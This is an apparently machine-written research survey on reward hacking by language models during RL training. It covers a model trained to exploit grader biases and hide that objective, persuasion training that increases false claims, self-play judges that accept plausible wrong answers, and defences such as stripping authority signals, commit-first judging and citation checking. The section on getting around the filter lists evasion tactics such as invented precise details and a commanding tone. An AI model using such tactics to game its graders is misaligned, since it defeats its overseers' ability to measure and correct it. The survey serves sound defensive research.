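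A policy could generalise in this way by learning to infer what its grader rewards. OpenAI calls this *reward-seeking* on its alignment blog. The term covers a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader rewards without special prompting. Such a policy could agree with the user or add references whenever it expects the grader to reward doing so.

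### A model taught what graders reward

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) replicates an earlier Anthropic experiment and shows that a model can apply what it has read about graders without practising every case. Llama 3.3 70B first learned from synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases, including giving odds alongside percentages, recommending films and encouraging people to vote.

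The researchers then used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer exploited more of the biases. To hold out five biases, they removed every example in which one of the five applied or appeared. DPO still made the model exploit those five more often. Fine-tuning only on the high-scoring answers generalised less well.

They also found an internal feature that became active whenever the model exploited any of several unrelated biases, and when it read the documents about them. This suggests a common mechanism for exploiting the biases, although the feature also responds to technical subjects such as chemistry.

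The model had read about all five held-out biases, so it did not discover them by exploring. If a policy's training text describes graders that favour citations or credentials, and the policy has learned to exploit other grader biases, it might make more authority claims before any grader has rewarded it for doing so. But Sheshadri and colleagues set out to build a model that exploits grader biases, so their result does not show how often ordinary training would produce one.

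After further training to hide the objective, the model almost never revealed it, even to an automated questioner that had information about the biases. A developer who relied on asking the model would probably have missed the objective.

### Training on a simulated audience

Companies and campaigns have a direct reason to train models on an audience's reactions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini served as an LLM judge, playing 20 audience members with different biographies and comparing two messages at a time. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the messages that most of the audience chose. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the audience's written reasons.

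GPT-4o then looked for false or misleading statements by comparing each message with the product description, biography or news article it was based on. The table gives the share of messages that contained any.

| Type of message and model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
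| Campaign statements, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The largest increase El and Zou report is 188.6% more disinformation, a rise from about 17 problem posts to 49 among the 1,024 test articles. Qwen's problem sales pitches rose only from about 9 to between 13 and 15, which chance could easily produce. El and Zou repeated GPT-4o's check three times, which measures the check's consistency but not whether a newly trained policy would behave the same way. Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

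Results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they used demographic details instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales pitches still rose, by an average of 18% relative to its starting rate. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and disinformation in social media posts fell in three of the four combinations of model and method.

Real people found pitches from the Llama policy trained on choices and reasons somewhat more attractive than the original model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

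One trained policy described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Such specific details can make a seller seem well informed. The five checks covered misrepresentation, populism, encouragement of unsafe behaviour and two kinds of disinformation, but none counted claims of expertise or references.

### Selecting replies that change people's minds

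Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effects of persuasive AI on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed a political issue with a language model and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, they generated at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N selection).

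In two Llama models that the researchers had trained for ordinary conversation, selecting replies with a reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points. It also added an average of 1.15 fact-checkable claims per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. A later study found smaller increases, of 0.80 points in persuasion and 0.32 claims per conversation, in models that had already received their developers' full post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies varied less, so the reward model had less to choose from.

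Asking for facts had a larger effect on accuracy. When told to persuade people with information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Across all conditions, conversations averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation. Under the combination of model, prompt and selection that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 per conversation.

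The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information made more of its claims inaccurate but did not make it significantly more persuasive. Fine-tuning the Llama models on successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 points and had no clear effect on persuasion. People apparently responded to the amount of information, and the models made more mistakes when they supplied more of it.

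The number of claims may not explain all of the reward model's effect. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 claims added by selection would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rate may not hold for selection, but other features of the chosen replies, such as tone, structure or appeals to expertise, could explain some of the remainder. Researchers could test for authority claims by counting how often the replies chosen by the reward model name a study, cite an expert or state a credential, compared with the replies it rejected at the same turn.

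## Removing authority signals before grading

Metadata stripping removes authority claims, such as "as a food microbiologist", and any information about who wrote an answer before the grader scores it, so the grader cannot reward them. Experiments on finished texts show that labels naming an author change verdicts and that rewriting the style reduces some biases. No published study appears to have trained a policy by reinforcement learning on answers stripped of authority claims, so the effect on a policy's behavior can only be inferred.

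### Three layers of stripping

A developer can delete the labels around an answer, mask the claims of authority inside it, or rewrite it completely.

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | What it blocks | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label removal | The answer with its author, institution, model name and date | The answer's text | Provenance labels | Everything the policy wrote |
| Masking | The text | The text without credentials, self-assessments or statements of confidence | Self-described expertise, self-assessment and explicit confidence | Tone, jargon, layout, and references unless the filter removes them too |
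| Rewriting | The masked text | The same content in a standard style, or a list of claims | Most of the tone and layout | Invented details that look like facts |

Some evaluations already remove source labels routinely. In *VisProve* (2026), a project on answering questions about scientific documents, GPT-5.6 Luna graded each answer against a reference without seeing which system had written it. Dates should be removed too. When Marioriyad and colleagues labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels, GPT-4o's choices on factual questions shifted by 30 percentage points towards the answer labelled 2025.

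Removing labels makes little difference in training. GRPO compares answers from a single policy, so a label naming that policy would affect all their scores alike and mostly cancel out. Removing labels matters more when a developer fits a reward model to comparisons between answers from different authors.

Authority claims are easy to remove when they appear in a fixed part of the answer. PPO-C, for example, removes a stated confidence score before the reward model grades the answer. In ordinary prose, a language model is usually needed to find the claims. It should delete them completely, because a placeholder such as "[credential]" would still show the grader that the answer had claimed a credential.

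With the claim extraction prompt in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), a model rewrites an answer as short, neutrally worded factual statements, usually 8 to 15, and leaves out framing sentences and repetition. Statements can lose their meaning when separated, so *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) includes a step that restores the context. For example, "The court's decision affected abortion laws" becomes a claim about the Supreme Court and *Roe v. Wade*.

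### Two answers about rice

Suppose a policy writes two answers about how long cooked rice keeps. One makes empty claims of authority, while the other cites a real source and includes a justified warning.

| Stage | Answer with empty claims | Answer with a real source and warning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Author: human expert. "As a food microbiologist, I'm certain it keeps for four days if you cool it quickly. A 2019 university study confirmed this. I have checked current guidance." | Author: language model. "It keeps for four days if you cool it quickly, but I'm not sure that holds if it stood out overnight. The food agency's guide, linked here, covers that case." |
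| After label removal | The same text, with no author | The same text, with no author |
| After masking | "It keeps for four days if you cool it quickly. A 2019 university study confirmed this." | "It keeps for four days if you cool it quickly. The food agency's guide, linked here, covers rice that stood out overnight." |
| After claim extraction, with sources dropped | Cooked rice keeps for four days if cooled quickly. | Cooked rice keeps for four days if cooled quickly. |

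Stripping removes the invented profession and study, but it also removes the link and the warning that someone who left rice out overnight would need. The grader must then give both answers the same score, so the policy gains nothing by including a real source or expressing real uncertainty.

If a claim extractor keeps sources, an invented study could look like additional content. The extractor would list "A 2019 university study found that rice keeps for four days" as a separate claim because it has the form of a factual statement.

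Graders tend to penalise hedges more than they reward emphasis, so a filter that deleted only phrases like "I'm certain" would leave most of the bias towards confidence in place. Deleting hedges too would prevent that penalty, but the grader could no longer see that the answer had expressed doubt.

### Evidence from labels and formatting

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth et al., 2025) tested nine language models as reviewers of 252 machine learning papers while varying the author's details. In 94.2% of comparisons, Ministral 8B gave an accepted paper the same whole-number rating whether the author's university was highly ranked or lower-ranked. But its expected rating, calculated from the probabilities it gave each number, was higher for the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and lower in 26.6%. Deleting the university's name removes the cue for both kinds of rating.

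*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers with identical content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score, the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time on the same pairs. Putting every answer in the same format should remove this bias, but Soumik's nine strategies changed the judging procedure, not the answers' formatting.

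### Evidence from rewriting

The closest tests of rewriting concern *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. A judge can recognise its own writing without a label, much as it might recognise an expert's tone without a stated credential. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), changing the style of the answers reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The self-preference score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

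More thorough rewriting can make self-preference worse. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) asked judges to compare their own answers about long passages with another model's. Replacing just two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made judges less likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. When the researchers then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both would be in the judge's style, judges became more likely to choose their own wrong answers.

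Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that each judge chose the answer it agreed with once the answers no longer differed in style. Similarly, a uniform style would stop an authority-biased grader from rewarding an expert tone, but the grader's mistaken beliefs about rice would still affect the score.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student math solutions that a judge had graded badly and rewrote them in a standard format while keeping their logic. The judge still made a large error on 88.9% of them. These cases were deliberately hard, but they suggest that tidying the presentation does little when a judge can't follow the reasoning.

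A developer also has to process every answer in a comparison the same way. When Feuer and colleagues compressed one model's answers as much as possible and left the opponent's at full length, the model's score fell by 63%, far more than when they introduced an error into an important fact. If only one answer were reduced to a list of claims, a grader would probably respond to the difference in format.

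### Telling the judge to ignore the signals

A warning in the judge's instructions takes less effort than a filter and lets the judge see the whole answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested such a warning on its pairs, each containing a wrong answer with invented citations and a correct answer without them. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer.

| Judge | Standard instructions | Warned about authority signals | Asked to review its own verdict |
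|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Reviewing the verdict afterwards helped less. In a typical failure, the judge identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still described its original choice as unbiased.

These gains are hard to interpret because the citations were always in the wrong answer. A judge that reacted to the warning by marking down every cited answer would also have improved. A fairer test would put real citations in half of the correct answers and measure how often the warned judge still chose those answers. Even at 90.6% accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in almost one pair in ten, and a policy trained against it could learn which invented citations still worked.

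### What blind peer review shows

Scientific journals and conferences have tried hiding authors' identities from reviewers. In *single-blind* review, the reviewers know who wrote a paper. In *double-blind* review, neither side knows who the other is.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a controlled experiment on 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. Most papers had two reviewers who could see the authors' names and institutions and two who couldn't. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of quality, then tested what else predicted a positive review from the reviewers who saw the names. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. For a paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a positive review, a famous author would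 raise the chance to about 41%.

The blind scores are noisy. Two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.38, so some of the apparent advantage of famous authors could reflect real quality that the scores missed. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw the authors' names bid more often for papers from top institutions.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided this difficulty in *Nobel and Novice* by inviting more than 3,300 researchers to review the same paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no names and 65% of those who saw only the associate's name. Removing the names would thus have removed both the laureate's advantage and the associate's handicap. The result concerns one paper,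 and more of the invited researchers agreed to review it when they saw the laureate's name.

Blinding a whole conference had a smaller effect. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) studied a machine learning conference that began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Scores fell for the third of papers with the most prestigious authors, but acceptances didn't change significantly, probably because many of those papers were well above the threshold. Reviewers also disagreed more once the names were hidden. If LLM judges also rely on a shared cue, removing it could make them agree less without making their grades less accurate.

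### Guessing the author, and losing the context

Anonymized text still contains clues to who wrote it. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three computing conferences to name an author if they thought they could. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who guessed were right 72% to 85% of the time. For a quarter to a half of the papers, at least one reviewer correctly identified an author.

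Language models may be better than researchers at guessing who wrote a paper. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B only a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty researchers did so 11% of the time, which is below the 20% expected from guessing, so the gap probably overstates the model's advantage. When the other candidates worked on very similar topics, the model's shortlist averaged 2.78 of the five names and included the true author 51% of the time, no better than picking that many names at random.

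The best parallel to masking is an experiment on grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, because a contractor's staff removed identifying details from texts the applicants had already written. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) compared original and redacted versions of 1,200 applications. Redacting one application took two to eight hours, plus two to four for checking, and reviewers could still name the applicant or research group in 22% of reviews.

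On the original versions, white applicants scored 0.20 standard deviations better than matched Black applicants. Redaction halved the gap to 0.10, because white applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores did not change. The planned test of whether redaction affected the two groups differently was not significant (p = 0.17), but a second analysis with randomly chosen white applicants found a significant difference.

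Nakamura and colleagues give two explanations for the lower scores. Names and institutions may have given some applications an undeserved advantage, or redaction may have removed context that reviewers needed. For instance, a well-known specialist might have relied on their name instead of describing a method in detail. If so, applicants would adapt by including the details. A policy trained on stripped answers might adapt in the same useful way by explaining its advice, since credentials would no longer raise its score, but it could also invent the explanation.

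*The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) analysed a theoretical computer science conference that tried to keep authors' identities from shaping the first judgment by revealing them only after reviewers had submitted their initial reviews. Reviewers then changed the overall score in 7.1% of reviews, and the changes had no significant relation to the rank of the authors' institutions. An LLM judge could likewise score the stripped answer before seeing its sources. But if the judge could then change the score without checking the sources, a policy could again earn a reward by inventing them.

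### How a policy could get around the filter

During training, a policy submits thousands of responses to the grader and learns from every score, which authors in blind peer review don't do. It can therefore find authority signals that the filter doesn't remove, such as a commanding tone.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral dilemmas using a reward that the model generated itself. The model moved from weighing considerations to giving direct verdicts, and the reward favoured words of necessity such as "must" more than any other stylistic feature. A filter that deletes phrases such as "I'm certain" would therefore still leave "you must" in the text being graded.

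Jargon and precise-looking details can also survive. A policy could replace "a 2019 university study confirmed this" with an invented detail, such as "bacterial counts stay below the safe limit for 96 hours". The new sentence mentions no source or credential, so masking would keep it, and a claim extractor would list it as a fact. Rewriting in plain language would remove technical vocabulary but not the invented number.

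The rewriting model can also err in the policy's favor by correcting a weak answer while restyling it. This is one possible reason GPT-4o marked more answers correct after reformatting them in Su's test. The policy would then earn a reward for the rewriter's knowledge. A developer could check for this by comparing the rewritten answers with the originals and counting new or corrected facts.

An answer that can mislead a judge may also mislead a rewriter. The policies in Liu and colleagues' study invented platform rules and false endings. An extractor could easily list "the platform forbids this task" as a factual claim, which would give the grader the invented rule in neutral wording. In training, the filter and the grader are a single system, so a developer needs to measure their combined false-positive rate.

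### Ignoring a false claim and penalising it

Stripping makes a grader indifferent to the claims it removes. Write *f(y)* for the stripped version of answer *y*. If two answers *y₁* and *y₂* have the same stripped version, they get the same score, and the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)\,e^{r(f(y_1))/\beta}}{\pi_0(y_2)\,e^{r(f(y_2))/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}$$

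Training therefore doesn't change the relative frequency of authority claims. If 2% of the policy's answers claim a credential, and the claim is unrelated to the rest of the answer, about 2% still will after training. If earlier training has already raised the share to 54%, it stays at 54%.

Subtracting 0.405 points from each answer with a false credential, at a beta of 0.1, would bring the share of such answers from 54% back to about 2%. *IR³* (2026) similarly distinguishes between removing exploitable features in general and penalizing them. It proposes either training on a reward with those features removed or also subtracting their contribution, so that using them lowers the policy's reward.

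Authority claims can become more common even when the grader doesn't reward them. Suppose a policy claims a credential in 10% of its strong answers and 2% of its weak ones. If training raises the share of strong answers from 50% to 90%, the share of answers with a credential rises from 6% to 9.2%, even though every credential is removed before grading. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports that phrases echoing a scholarly persona spread even though they were slightly negatively associated with the reward.

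Users read the original answer, including everything the filter hid from the grader. A developer could show them the stripped version instead, but users would then lose the real sources and warnings too.

A developer can safely penalise an authority claim only if the training setup can recognise when it is false. A language model has no career, so a first-person claim to be a practising microbiologist is false unless the user has asked for fiction or role-play, and a filter that finds the claim can also deduct points for it. A reference, by contrast, may be real, and deducting points for every reference would teach the policy to leave out the good ones. Penalising only false references requires a grader that can look them up.

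## Graders that check the answer or its sources

A grader that has its own evidence has less reason to rely on a claim of authority. It can solve the problem itself, look up a cited source, or search for documents relevant to each statement. In arithmetic, such checks greatly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted. They also made longer answers more accurate and better sourced. None of the experiments measured stated credentials, so it is an inference that the checks help with those too.

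### A judge that approved its own model's mistakes

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts, a form of *self-play*. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems and judged them without a reference answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou ran two rounds with each of three random seeds. The gold check compared final answers with the dataset's solutions. Zhou kept accuracy low by using a restricted answer format that suppressed reasoning, which left many mistakes for the judge to catch.

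On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead, the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy barely changed, so the judge's reward caused the gap to widen.

After training, the wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and neatly structured, but they contained arithmetic errors. The policy had apparently learned to make plausible errors, not to add credentials or references. The study therefore concerns a broader weakness of judges that grade without a reference answer.

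If *a* is the policy's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate and *m* the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - am$$

In one run, *f* was about 0.91 and *m* about 0.035 after training. With an accuracy of 0.20, the formula gives a gap of 0.72, close to the three-run average of 0.74. The gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*, so it must be small when the policy is usually right. When the models could reason at length and were right 76% to 88% of the time, the gap was 0.09 to 0.13.

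With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Why adding judges did not help

Ensembles of reward models are a common defence against overoptimisation, as *RubricArmor* (2026) notes. Zhou tested a strict version with LLM judges, in which an answer passed only if judges from three model families all accepted it. For one of the three runs, the table shows the share of the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted.

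| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, not in the ensemble | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

This was the run in which the ensemble did best. Its average over the three runs after self-play was 65%.

If the three judges had made independent mistakes, they would all have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 48%, of the wrong answers. They actually all accepted 55%, barely below the Llama judge's own rate of 57%. Zhou attributes this to all three responding to how plausible an answer looks. An answer plausible enough to convince every judge will also pass a majority vote or any other rule in which more acceptances never count against an answer.

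Training against the ensemble raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the ensemble from 56% to 85%.

A strict ensemble would help against authority signals if at least one member ignored them. Some judges may do so. In Ye and colleagues' test, invented sources changed many of ChatGPT's verdicts but had little measurable effect on GPT-4-Turbo's. But that test used fixed answers, and a policy trained against both judges could learn to produce something that sways them both.

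### Answering before judging

Zhou then changed how the judge reached its verdict on a sample of 128 problems. When told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Under a *commit-first* rule, it had to write "My answer:" and its own solution before making any comparison, and could accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. With this rule, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout.

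Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which the displayed answer pulls the judge's reasoning towards it. A judge that has already written its own answer can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so if it worked independently, its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. Under the earlier instructions the rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, which shows that the judge had not worked independently even though it had been told to.

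The commit-first rule changed when the judge writes its own answer, but it also replaced a score with an exact match, which may account for part of the improvement. The token limit may matter too. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the model that solved problems independently had 2,048 and could reason at length. A stricter test would keep the matching rule and the token limit fixed and vary only the point at which the judge writes its own answer.

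In the rice example, a judge might write "four days" and then read an answer from a self-described microbiologist who recommends a week. That answer fails because it doesn't match the judge's, regardless of the credential. But if the self-described microbiologist also says four days, the answer passes despite the false credential. The rule also gives no credit for real sources or useful warnings.

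### What happened when this judge supplied the reward

For the training test, Zhou went further and hid the policy's answer from the judge. The judge solved each problem itself, and the policy earned a reward only if its final answer matched the judge's. Across three seeds and two rounds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be up to 1%. This reward prevented the exploitation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

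The Gemma policy showed no inflation in any of the three runs with the same kind of reward. One of the seeds had shown no inflation under the ordinary judge either, so only two of the runs test the defence.

The judge has to be able to solve the problem. Zhou tested this limit on 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and each judge chose one by best-of-N selection. Hidden unit tests were the standard for correctness. The figures below are the share of selected programs that the judge accepted minus the share that passed the tests, in percentage points.

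| Judge | Scores the program it is shown | Commits to its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reported | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Not reported | 22.5 |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. It helped the 8-billion-parameter judge, but a gap of more than 20 points remained, and the next larger model did no better. The gap may have persisted because checking whether a program agrees with the judge's own solution is a looser test than matching two whole numbers.

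The method is also limited by mistakes that the judge and the policy share. A judge that solves 60% of problems could in principle accept 40% of wrong answers, and it would approach that figure if it made the same errors as the policy. Models trained on similar text may well share popular misconceptions. The method also requires a final answer that can be matched, and an essay or a page of medical advice does not have one.

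### Checking a source step by step

For open-ended answers, a grader can check the sources. It has to match each claim to its reference, confirm that the reference exists, open it, and decide whether it supports the claim.

Matching a claim to its source is easy if the policy cites fixed identifiers. In DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues extract each claim with its cited identifiers, then look up the identifiers in a store of retrieved passages. References in ordinary prose are harder to match, and *CiteAudit* (2026) notes that existing tools often make errors when a reference departs from the standard format. A grader can't look up "a 2019 university study", so a strict grader would treat that claim as unsourced.

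Software can confirm that a reference exists by testing its web address or identifier and comparing its title and authors with bibliographic databases. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes these checks as inexpensive enough to run on a whole bibliography. It recommends that a person review any reference that fails, because databases have gaps. Training moves too quickly for such reviews, so a reward based on these checks alone could teach a policy to avoid real but obscure sources.

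*AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) reports that its system wrongly flagged fewer than five legitimate sources among 1,212 references. It checked a doctoral thesis with 916 references in 90 minutes, or about six seconds each. For training, however, missing a fabricated source matters more than flagging a real one, because a policy can learn to produce fabrications that pass. Some fabrications passed Naboulsi's database lookup.

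A real source may also have been retracted. Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism exists and makes the claim that people cite it for, so it would pass checks for existence and support. To catch the retraction, a grader would also have to search a list such as the Retraction Watch database, which has more than 60,000 entries according to *sciwrite-lint* (2026).

*Understanding before verifying* (2026) estimates that checking a citation costs $0.011, of which about $0.010 is for searching the full text of the cited article. At that rate, checking a training step of 256 answers with three citations each would cost about $8.45, and 1,000 such steps would cost about $8,400. The cost would be lower if the developer stored and reused the results for sources that came up repeatedly.

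The last step is to judge whether the source supports the claim, which a database lookup cannot do. *SemanticCite* (2025) argues for a category of partial support, because a source often backs the main point but not its context. DR Tulu's judge gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one, so a policy cannot avoid the check by leaving doubtful claims unsourced.

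A review of 15 studies, cited by *sciwrite-lint*, found that 14.5% of human authors' citations misrepresented their source, mostly in serious ways. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* says that current tools don't reliably catch real papers cited for claims those papers don't make. Training a policy against such a checker would create an incentive to replace invented references with real, loosely related ones.

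Developers have closed some of these loopholes. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, deducts points when an output has more than 3.5 citations per source. Zhang and colleagues require the supported facts to form a chain that leads to the answer, so a well-sourced but irrelevant fact does not complete the chain. As described earlier, rewards for supported citations improved sourcing in DR Tulu and in the agent from Zhang and colleagues.

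### Checking claims that have no citation

A grader can also search for evidence on every factual claim, whether or not the answer cites anything. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. The original version took about two minutes per answer. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, which made it fast enough for reinforcement learning.

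Rewarding only the share of supported claims had an obvious flaw, since an answer with a single true claim gets a perfect score. The policy duly wrote less. Rewarding the number of supported claims as well created another. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The final reward therefore had three parts:

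$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\ln(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

Here *T* is the number of claims, *F* is the number that the search supports, and λ and μ are weights. An LLM judge makes the comparison in the last term. Across six benchmarks, training lowered the share of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of supported claims by 23%. The evaluation used the original VeriScore, so it was not fully independent of the reward.

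An answer with four claims, all supported, gets 4/5, or 0.80, from the first term. Adding a sentence about an invented study that the search can't find lowers this by 0.13, to 4/6, or 0.67. The invented study could still raise the total score if it persuaded the LLM judge in the last term and μ was large enough. The phrase "As a food microbiologist" may not lower the first term, since a claim extractor could easily skip it.

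In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if no retrieved document contradicted it and 0 otherwise. The verifier checked the whole answer at once, which was two to four times faster than checking each claim. The share of incorrect claims in long answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 39.3%. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a policy trained on VeriScore.

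A single error loses the whole reward, so good style can't make up for a false claim. But the verifier checks only for contradictions, which lets unsupported authority claims through. Retrieved pages are unlikely to deny that an unnamed university ran a study in 2019, or that the writer is a microbiologist, so both claims would pass. A grader that required support could mark down the claim about the study. The reward still removes most of the incentive to make such claims, because they can't earn the reward for an answer that contradicts the documents.

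### Rules against self-praise at Moonshot

Rubrics can also address authority signals by naming them. The Chinese AI lab Moonshot published the rubrics its K2 model used to grade its own open-ended answers during training. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), answers must not open by complimenting the user or the question. They must also avoid "explicit justification", meaning any statement of why the answer is good or how it met the request.

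The ban on justification targets self-assessment, and the policies in Liu and colleagues' study would have broken it by praising their own refusals. But the judge in that study was told to mark down manipulative text and failed to recognise it, so such a rule works only if the judge can tell when an answer breaks it.

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident and assertive, even on ambiguous questions, so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. It attributes this to rules that forbid self-praise, disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to rubrics that reward a single, decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation. The ban on hedging appears only in the discussion of limitations, not in the two published rules. Moonshot did not measure the effect, but it is consistent with the penalty on expressing doubt that Fein and colleagues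 measured in reward models.

*Kimi K2* suggests that later versions might treat calibrated uncertainty more carefully. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes graders that score answers for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, level of detail and strict instruction following. Moonshot used them on top of verified rewards, with several alternative rubrics to make reward hacking harder. The report's account of these rewards does not mention hedging or calibrated uncertainty, so it gives no sign that Moonshot had fixed the problem.

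### When the grader misapplies the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated failures in which the grader credits criteria that the answer does not meet from failures in which the rubric omits something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the gold-standard check.

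Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the new credit that the weaker grader gave late in training was therefore undeserved. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with that grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

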